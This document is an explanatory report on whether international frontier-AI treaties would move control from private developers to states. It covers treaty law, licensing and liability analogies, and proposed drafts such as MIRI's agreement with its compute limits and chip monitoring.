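# Do international AI treaties necessarily shift control of frontier AI from firms to states?

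## The argument that AI treaties lead to state custody

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the systems developers are training to surpass them. Most frontier developers are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Treaties are agreements between governments, so a government that signed one on frontier AI would be making promises about companies it does not own.

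Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments own and operate nuclear weapons, whereas large companies do most AI development. When Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap missiles, each only had to give orders to its own forces. A government that promises to limit AI training has to make a company comply. Some people conclude that any serious treaty would force governments to license, monitor or absorb their AI companies, and that global rules would eventually put states in control of the technology.

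On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build these systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

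### How a frontier model is made

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, usually thousands of them in one or more data centres. These calculations are counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many treaty proposals focus on this total because it depends on physical objects that inspectors can find. Scher estimates that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a medium-sized or large town. A cap on FLOP limits the size of a training run, but Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a cap because training data and algorithms improve too.

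Training produces the model weights, a computer file of numbers that store everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model.

Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. A developer may offer the model as an online service while keeping the weights on its own machines, publish the weights for anyone to download, or reserve the model for its own staff. The distinction matters for treaties because a ban on training prevents the model from being made, whereas a ban on release leaves a finished model inside the company, where employees can use it and spies can try to steal it.

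### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A treaty binds the states that join it, and nobody else.
2. Private companies build frontier AI.
3. A state can keep a promise about what those companies do only by controlling them.
4. Control strong enough for that purpose is custody, meaning that a public body holds the weights or the chips, or directs what the company trains.
5. Therefore a treaty on frontier AI brings state custody.

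Treaties bind only states, almost by definition, but companies can make international promises of their own. President Macron of France said in November 2026 that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The Paris Call is a declaration, not a treaty, but Macron also argued that agreement to its principles should be a condition of market access. A company that had to sign in order to sell would face pressure that did not come through its home government.

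Few people dispute that companies build frontier AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, finds no publicly known frontier project under a national government or an international organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all intellectual work.) But private ownership does not give these companies full freedom of action, especially in China. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that the Chinese state steers private and quasi-private developers through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power.

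The serious disagreement begins with the premise that a state must control companies in order to answer for them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governing something does not mean controlling it absolutely, and that governments often get compliance through incentives such as fines, liability for damage and easier access to markets. Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball designed the scheme for domestic use, and its value to a treaty partner would depend on what states have promised. A scheme that most developers join may be enough if the promise is to raise safety standards across the industry. But a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee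 that nobody will carry out a certain kind of training run, because the developer most likely to break the rule can decline to join.

Bostrom's paper gives reason to doubt that strong state control requires custody. In the arrangement it describes, shareholders around the world own the AGI company and its managers run it, while the host government can block a line of development, forbid a product or insist on vetting technical staff. These are extensive powers, but the company keeps the weights. By contrast, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market think tank R Street, treats even an equity stake or a profit-sharing "partnership" as a soft form of nationalisation, and licensing and review procedures as part of what nationalisation would bring. On that view, strong state control is already close to custody.

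Some of the argument's force comes from an ambiguity in the word "control". If it means any influence strong enough to change what a company does, a state clearly needs control to keep its promise, but a heavy fine would be enough, and that falls far short of custody. If it means command over weights, chips or training, then control is custody by definition, and the doubtful claim is that nothing weaker would work. The five steps give no reason to think weaker measures would fail, so that claim needs separate support.

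### What "necessarily" could mean

The claim that treaties necessarily lead to state custody may mean that international law requires a state that has accepted limits on frontier AI to take control of its developers. This is the strictest reading and the easiest to test, because one can check whether the law contains such a duty.

On the practical reading, the law may leave governments free to choose their methods, but no treaty would work without state custody. Whether this is true depends largely on the treaty's purpose. States could exchange reports of serious AI incidents without taking anything from companies. A limit on training is harder to enforce without custody, because each side would want to know that the other was not hiding a training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the governments of the United States and China could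 check on each other, mainly for secret violations. Some of the methods it considers need the inspected party's cooperation but do not rely on its honesty. If such methods work, a company might keep its chips and still satisfy a suspicious foreign government.

On the political reading of the argument, state custody is only likely once a treaty exists. A treaty could give ministries new legal powers, expert staff and an ongoing reason to use them, and officials might go further than the text required. Companies would also try to influence the outcome, though not all in the same direction. Finke expects those with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever conditions would loosen the limits. But Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, recounts that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went before the Security Council in September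 2026 to ask for international cooperation and common testing standards. Such a tendency does not mean that treaties necessarily lead to state custody, but it may be what worries most people who make the argument.

### Licensing, monitoring and absorption

Under licensing, a company needs a public authority's permission before it begins an activity. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, wants to require licences before development and again before release, and to make the company guarantee that its system is safe and controllable. A licensing authority can refuse permission, but it does not ordinarily choose what the company builds, and the company keeps its staff, chips and weights. Conditions can accumulate, however, and a licence with enough of them begins to resemble a set of instructions.

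Monitoring varies more widely. In a light form, a company files a report when it starts a large training run. In the heavy form that Scher describes, governments gather AI chips into facilities that an international agency can watch. This idea is connected with the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Only the heavy form raises the question of who holds the chips.

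Absorption means that the developer becomes part of a state, or of a body that several states run together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the national form, in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with a purely American one and argues that the international version would place tighter limits on any single country's power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a partial form, a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms, alongside domestic rules, an international agency and an agreement on chips.

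### Five control rights

The choice between firms and states is too coarse to describe these arrangements, because control over frontier AI includes at least five separate powers: owning the developer, holding the weights and chips, deciding what is trained, deciding what is released, and knowing what is happening. Each power has four possible levels of public control. At level 0, the firm acts alone. At level 1, it must report. At level 2, a public body can refuse permission. At level 3, a public body directs the activity or holds the asset.

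| Control right | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the developer | Shareholders buy and sell freely | Firm reports who owns it | Government can veto a sale | State holds a controlling stake |
| Holding weights and chips | Firm keeps them where it likes | Firm reports location and security | Firm needs permission to move or copy them | Public body holds them or directs their use |
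| Deciding what is trained | Firm decides | Firm reports planned runs | Firm needs a permit for large runs | Public body chooses the runs |
| Deciding what is released | Firm decides | Firm gives notice | Regulator can block release | Public body decides who gets access |
| Knowing what is done | Firm tells what it chooses | Firm must report | Firm needs clearance to share or withhold results | Public inspectors or instruments gather the facts directly |

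A company might train a model on its own chips, report the run to a regulator, and then be refused permission to release the model. Its shareholders still own what they owned before, and the weights have not moved. The company sits at level 0 for ownership and for weights and chips, level 1 for training and knowledge, and level 2 for release. It is misleading to say that either "the firm" or "the state" controls this model. The Cairo Review reports a similar case from 2026, in which the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public.

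State custody here means level 3 for weights, chips or training decisions, regardless of who owns the shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that the government should own half of each large AI company. That would raise ownership to level 3 or close to it, but would not by itself give the government custody of any chips. Conversely, a ministry that directs a company's training runs has custody even if it owns no stock. *Soft Nationalization* uses that term for the many policy levers by which a government can increase its control without taking full ownership. A government could use most of them without changing the ownership level in the first row of the table.

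### The need for a baseline

A treaty causes a shift only if the shift would not have happened anyway, so its effect should be measured against a baseline, which is the state control that would exist without the treaty. Suppose that a country signs a treaty in 2028 and in the same year gives a regulator the power to block releases. If the country's legislature was about to create that power for its own reasons, the treaty did not cause release to move from level 0 to level 2, although a comparison of before and after would suggest that it did.

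Nobody can observe the future part of that baseline, and informed people disagree even about its direction. Guterres said in Barbados that power is now moving from states to a small number of companies and people, allAfrica reports. The Cairo Review describes power moving towards states, and treats Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military uses of its models as one sign. It forecasts that the United States will move from compulsory reporting to conditional permission and then to integrating developers into defence work, with outright seizure reserved for a crisis. None of these steps depends on a treaty. Both descriptions could be right about different control rights, since companies may be gaining influence over economies and public life while governments gain a say over what companies release.

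The baseline also differs between countries. China already supervises AI firms more closely than the United States does, so a treaty that required the same level of supervision from both could change much more in the United States than in China.

A treaty might even leave states with less control than they would otherwise have taken. Bostrom suggests that governments pledge not to nationalise an AGI company and write the pledge into laws and treaties. The Cairo Review argues that without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each government may read the other's dealings with its AI companies as preparation for conflict, and pull its own companies closer. Neither effect is certain, but the five-step argument leaves out both because it covers only the control that a treaty adds.

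### What each kind of evidence can show

On the legal reading, treaty law can show what a state owes its treaty partners when a private company causes harm, but not whether a lawful method of compliance would work. The texts of proposed AI agreements show which control rights their drafters thought they had to move, and how far. No government has adopted these drafts, so they are evidence of how agreements might be designed, not of how states behave.

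Under older international regimes, governments have made joint rules for nuclear and chemical plants, seabed mining, banks and the diamond trade, and private firms work in all of these fields. Internet names and addresses are different because a private non-profit corporation, ICANN, coordinates them and governments only advise it. One clear case of states keeping a demanding promise about private firms without taking them over would refute the universal claim that treaties require state custody. It would settle less about AI, because an AI model, unlike a chemical plant, can be copied onto a disk.

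On the practical reading, the answer depends on an engineering question, which is whether one government can verify that another country's developers are complying while the companies keep their chips and weights. That may change as the hardware improves. The powers that states already hold over developers are the current baseline. Scenarios of government takeover, with and without a treaty, are the weakest evidence of the six because they are imagined accounts of how officials would act under pressure, but there is little other evidence about a crisis that has not yet happened.

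## What treaty law requires states to do about private companies

The strictest version of the argument is that a state that accepts limits on frontier AI has a legal duty to take control of its developers. Two articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (text at Trans-Lex) seem to support this. Article 26 requires states to perform in good faith every treaty in force for them, and Article 27 bars them from using domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A government that had promised to cap training runs could not excuse a breach by saying that its constitution protects private business or that its parliament voted down the implementing bill.

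Domestic law can prevent a state from meeting a treaty obligation, even though it does not excuse the breach. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to give about 50 Mexican prisoners a fresh review of their cases, because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the prisoners, a few months later. The United States was still in breach of its obligation. An AI treaty of the same type would bind the United States but give the federal government no new power over companies until Congress acted.

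### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The usual guide to state responsibility is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces. It is also responsible for the acts of companies that exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, and of anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. When an ordinary private company acts on its own initiative, its conduct is generally not an act of the state.

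Owning shares in a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what the company does. Under the Commission's commentary, a state-owned company is separate from the state unless the company exercises public authority or the state directs the conduct in question. A government could therefore reach level 3 on the control scale for ownership without becoming responsible for every training run. If it reached level 3 for training decisions, the runs would count as its own acts.

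Treaty law gives a government a legal reason not to develop frontier AI itself. If a private developer breaks a national limit on training, its government has at worst failed to prevent the violation, but if a ministry chose to do the training run, the government committed the violation itself.

A state can still break the law when private people cause harm, because it may have a separate duty to stop them. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it found Iran in breach for failing to protect the embassy. It treated the occupation as Iran's own conduct once the country's leaders had endorsed it. Most of the law on dangerous private activity follows the court's approach to the initial attack, so whether a state is in breach depends on how much it had promised to prevent.

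### One promise, written two ways

Suppose two governments agree that no training run will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. At the chip speed used earlier, a run of that size would need roughly 290,000 chips for 100 days. A company in one of the countries then splits a run above the limit among several data centres, falsifies its reports and finishes before anyone notices.

The drafters could have written the promise as a duty of result: "No training run above this limit shall take place in the territory of a party." The government would then be in breach as soon as a run passed the limit, even if it had licensed every data centre and prosecuted every earlier offender. Only a few narrow defences, such as an event wholly beyond its control, would excuse it. The other government could demand that the violation stop and that its partner repair the damage. If the breach were serious enough, it could suspend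 the treaty.

The drafters could instead have written a duty of due diligence: "Each party shall take all appropriate measures to prevent training runs above this limit." Under that wording, the company's deception would not settle the matter. A tribunal would ask what laws the government had passed, whether it enforced them, and what it knew or should have known. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to be vigilant in enforcing them against public and private operators. A licensing law without inspectors would probably fail that test for a technology as dangerous as treaty drafters consider frontier AI to be.

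| What happens | Duty of result | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| A company evades a well-enforced licensing system | Breach | No breach, if the government acts once it finds out |
| Officials ignore a credible tip and the run goes ahead | Breach | Breach |
| The country has no relevant law, but no company attempts a run | No breach | Arguably a breach |
| A ministry orders the run | Breach | Breach |

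In its 2011 advisory opinion, the seabed tribunal interpreted a promise "to ensure" something as a duty to make best efforts, even though the phrase sounds like a guarantee. Negotiators who want a treaty to guarantee something about training runs would have to say so explicitly.

Neither version prescribes a method. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, says in the explanatory report on its AI convention that human-rights law generally lets states choose how to meet their obligations, as long as the result conforms to them. The same logic holds for a cap on training. A state that met the cap through permits, chip registers and heavy fines would comply with the treaty as fully as one that nationalised its data centres.

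The duty of result does, however, make partial controls riskier for a state. Suppose a licensing system leaves each of ten developers with a 1% chance a year of carrying out a forbidden run undetected. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, in a single year, and about 39% over five years. These figures are invented, but a government facing similar odds might well prefer to guard the chips itself to avoid a breach. It would still have no legal duty to do so, and the officials guarding the chips could break the rules too.

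### Private companies in outer space

States have accepted unusually heavy responsibility for private companies in at least one field, space. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union proposed to reserve space for governments. The United States, where AT&T had just paid for the Telstar communications satellite, refused. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was the compromise. It makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

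Many lawyers take the first part to mean that a private company's conduct in space counts as the state's own, which goes well beyond the ordinary rule. A companion treaty of 1972 requires a launching state to pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. If responsibility for companies forced governments to take them over, we would expect that to have happened in the space industry.

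Governments mostly chose licensing. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and requires operators to carry insurance, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises satellites to use radio frequencies. SpaceX, a private company, now launches more rockets to orbit than any government does. American space companies are at level 2 on the control scale for launch decisions and far below level 3 for ownership of their rockets.

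The system has not stopped every unauthorized launch. In January 2018, a start-up called Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission because it was concerned that they were too small to track reliably. The company paid a $900,000 penalty and stayed in business. A treaty partner could tolerate that, since four stray satellites do limited harm. One forbidden training run might do much more harm, and copies of the resulting weights could still exist after the company was fined.

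The record of spaceflight shows that a state can answer for private activity, authorise it and supervise it continuously without taking it over. Article VI should not be credited with the industry's success, however, because government agencies dominated spaceflight for decades under the same text, and NASA contracts helped to keep SpaceX alive in its early years. "Continuing supervision" also takes less effort in space than it would inside a data centre, because launches are easy to see.

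### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, gives governments much more discretion. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice and may change it at any time.

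The second option can require very little of states. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the duty is binding but does not necessarily call for new legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. According to Digital Watch, the organisation's own Parliamentary Assembly noted that private companies develop many AI systems, called the weaker coverage a significant loophole, and urged member states to apply the convention to companies in full. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

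The declarations so far show how much a party's choice about private actors matters. The Dutch government's Treaty Database includes three of them in its record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the European Union will rely on its AI Act, which it adopted in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. The EU regulates developers quite closely, but that control belongs in the baseline because the convention did not cause it.

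The convention would have little effect on frontier developers. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A large internal training run would normally fall under that last exclusion.

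The convention is also not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it had 21 signatures by its second anniversary, and the EU had become the first party to ratify it, in May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China has not signed.

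### Whether states already have a duty to regulate dangerous AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing international law requires governments to act against the risk of human extinction from AI, even without a new treaty.

Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible threats. Treaties on climate, the sea, biodiversity and chemicals include versions of it. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle grew out of concern for human life and now applies beyond the environment, and that AI meets its threshold because many leading experts take the danger seriously. They then combine it with the right to life in human-rights treaties. Private companies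 have no duties under those treaties, so states must protect people from companies as well as from state officials.

Each step has respectable authority against it, and Druzin and colleagues cite much of it. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst limited the principle's reach in general international law to the environment. James Crawford, a judge of the International Court of Justice, described a weaker version in which precaution justifies regulation without requiring it. That version would help a government defend AI rules against a trade complaint, but it would not oblige a government to adopt any.

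State practice offers little support for a duty to regulate AI companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to carry out evaluations. Customary law develops from what states do because they believe they are obliged to, so the shortage of binding rules counts against the claim that states already accept such a duty. It is limited evidence, however, because the sample leaves out the United States and China, and the jurisdictions in it host no frontier developer. They would be regulating companies that, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they cannot license or tax.

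Even if the argument succeeds, the duties it supports would fall far short of custody. The closest court ruling that Druzin and colleagues discuss is *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), about pollution from a gold mine, in which the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to assess industrial risks seriously and to inform the public. The most demanding form of precaution would shift the burden of proof, requiring developers to show that a product is safe before a government allows it on the market. This would amount to licensing, level 2 on the control scale. Druzin and colleagues find the logic attractive for AI but concede that this reading lacks sufficient international support.

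The principle also refers to cost-effective measures. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are disputed. Druzin and colleagues reply that cost-effectiveness means choosing the cheapest way to achieve a given level of protection, and does not require weighing that protection against the benefits forgone. If they are right, the same test counts against nationalisation wherever a permit would protect people equally well. A duty that already exists would bind states even without an AI treaty, so any control it required would also be part of the baseline.

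### Treaties that make the operator pay

Treaties can also put a burden almost directly on companies. The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage channels liability to the operator of a nuclear installation. Victims sue the operator rather than its suppliers, and they do not have to prove fault. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. In return, claims against it are heard in a single forum, and national law may cap what it owes. The state where the plant is located must cover any shortfall in the insurance, up to the liability limit.

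Treaties on oil pollution follow a similar pattern. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed to make shipowners liable for spills without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance. When a spill costs more than the owner's limit, victims can claim from an international fund that companies receiving oil by sea pay into.

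These treaties bind only states, which must pass the necessary laws and let claimants sue in their courts. But the company bears the costs, and the state neither owns the tanker nor decides where it sails. A similar treaty for AI might require frontier developers to insure against the damage their models do, which would give insurers their own reasons to question developers about safety.

Liability suits some AI promises much better than others. It can compensate people when a misused model shuts down their hospital or power grid, but not when a catastrophe bankrupts the insurers. A rich company might also treat expected damages as one more cost of training. If a state promises that a certain kind of training run will never happen, liability could support a ban but would be a poor replacement for one.

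### What a takeover would cost

Domestic law can also make it harder for a state to take control of AI firms. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, normally market value. A treaty would not remove that requirement, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals. The Court has also limited the president's power to seize companies. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, it ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

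Chips are ordinary property for this purpose. Model weights also seem like strong candidates, since they are secret and very expensive to produce, and the US Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property whose taking requires payment. Regulation usually costs a government much less, because courts seldom order compensation for a rule that merely lowers a company's profits. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it distinguished this from inspections required as a condition of a licence or permit.

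Carrying out an AI treaty through custody would therefore cost the US government a large sum, while licensing with inspections would cost much less. That gives the government a reason to choose level 2, though Congress could still authorise a takeover (level 3) and pay for it. In many other countries, treaties that protect foreign investors create a comparable cost.

### From legal duties to government behaviour

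No one can predict from the law which lawful method a government will choose, or whether it will choose a lawful one. A government that fears a breach may want soldiers around the data centres even if its lawyers think a permit system would be enough. Another may ratify the treaty and then do very little. In its declaration, for example, Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" but names none. Cost, distrust of the other side and the mood of the legislature will affect these choices. A treaty's drafters can also influence them by specifying the institutions and procedures that each government must set up.

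## What proposed AI treaties would make governments do to developers

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The agreement's fifteen articles are meant to keep AI below a dangerous level, for decades if necessary. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft opens with the view that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

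Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections and updates the limits, and either country can veto its decisions. Other states can join the agreement, but they get a seat on the council only if its members add them.

Each party must follow the rules itself and impose them on everyone in its jurisdiction, but the wording varies in strength. Under Article I, a party "prohibits and prevents" work towards superintelligence, which sounds like a duty to achieve that result. Under Article V, a party "ensures" that large groups of chips are in declared facilities. The seabed tribunal read a similar promise as only a duty to make best efforts.

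### Permission to train

A company may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Nobody, including governments, may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models had already passed the main limit, and anyone could download some of them.

The company's government must report any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts and give the Technical Body access to all the code and data. The company may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body may ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and may order a halt if it sees worrying abilities.

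The article would therefore transfer power over training from firms to only two governments, those of the United States and China. A French company training a mid-sized model in France would need the consent of American and Chinese officials, but the French government would have no vote. An American company would depend on a Chinese inspector as well as an American one.

MIRI's companion version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads that power more widely. Its council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need only a majority, so the council could tighten the limits on American developers even if the US government objected. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and says it is not an expert in international law.

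The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP differs from a licence because it takes a power away from the company without giving it to the company's government. The one exception is that the Technical Body may authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, which would let officials choose which large models exist.

### How many companies the limits would catch

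The chip speed used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, is about 40% of an H100's rated speed in a common 16-bit number format. At that speed, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days, to perform 10²² operations. The other times below are calculated the same way.

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
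|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The MIRI draft assumes that chips use a faster 8-bit format and run at half their rated speed. At that rate, 16 chips need 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, while a large developer with 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours. The draft therefore requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. An owner just below that limit could still carry out a 10²² run undetected, and MIRI accepts that gap.

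The limit on training would apply well beyond a few leading laboratories. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge instead sets the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP and expects international rules to concentrate on five to ten very large companies.

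The rule on chips would apply to far more owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Universities, start-ups and small cloud companies would have to declare their machines. But most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so governments could register most of the computing power quickly, while finding the remaining owners would take much longer.

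A fixed limit would also weaken with time. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could supply in roughly three weeks. Governments could respond by lowering the limits until home computers were covered, or by stopping the research that makes training cheaper. MIRI considers monitoring home computers morally undesirable and chooses to restrict research.

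### What happens to chip owners

The notes to Article V explain that governments need not take ownership of any chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, if their owners accept monitoring. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments might offer cheap electricity to owners who cooperate, or buy the chips.

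The owner would still lose many of the usual rights of ownership. Moving or selling chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and the owner could throw away broken chips only under supervision. Inspectors could limit how fast the chips run or how they connect to each other, and would have the machines switched off if they could not verify what the machines were doing. The draft also allows for a device that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The owner could still earn money by running existing models, but would need permission for almost everything else.

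MIRI points out that governments already supervise some private businesses closely. American meat companies, for example, may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. A plant with a permanent inspector is still private. But meat inspectors check that a company is doing its ordinary work safely, while AI inspectors under this agreement would be there to stop a developer from doing the work it was founded to do.

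The text is less precise about how a government would bring the chips together. The notes suggest that the United States might take chips under the Fifth Amendment, which would be much closer to custody than inspection is. The timetable is also inconsistent. Article V gives governments 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster, but the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take about two years, according to an appendix. A government rushing to meet the 120-day deadline might prefer seizing chips to negotiating for them.

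### What happens to researchers

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored facilities. If the Technical Body bans a line of research outright, nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Medical, industrial and scientific applications remain legal if they do not advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

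Each government would have to assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who break the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier work. A footnote suggests that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

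These rules would give governments power over developers that does not depend on owning a company or its chips. The restrictions would still apply to an engineer who resigned and took another job. The draft also cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting a violation.

MIRI concedes that officials could abuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. It answers the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is more dangerous. Without an agreement, it expects a private company, perhaps working with a government, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. Perhaps one to ten people would then control the system, and if it obeyed them, they might gain unrivalled economic and military power. MIRI argues that a halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent this.

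That reply depends on MIRI's forecast. Readers who think superintelligence is distant, or that rival companies would restrain one another, will see little benefit in giving governments new powers over thousands of researchers. The safeguards are also uneven. A researcher's home government may oversee interviews by foreign officials, but this doesn't protect the researcher from the home government itself. Whistleblowers have some protection from their own governments because other parties to the treaty must offer them asylum. For everyone else, MIRI mentions narrow powers and transparency as possible safeguards but leaves governments to add them.

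### A treaty that lets frontier training continue

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which companies could keep training frontier models as long as a network of AI safety institutes accepts the risk. These institutes are government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. They would choose a FLOP threshold and test every model above it at intervals during development. If they judged a model's risk unacceptable, the company's government would have to make it pause.

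The institutes would need deep access for this work, in some cases to a model's weights and internal calculations. But the company would keep the model, and the treaty does not require it to move its chips. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, so other companies would do some of the supervising. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used.

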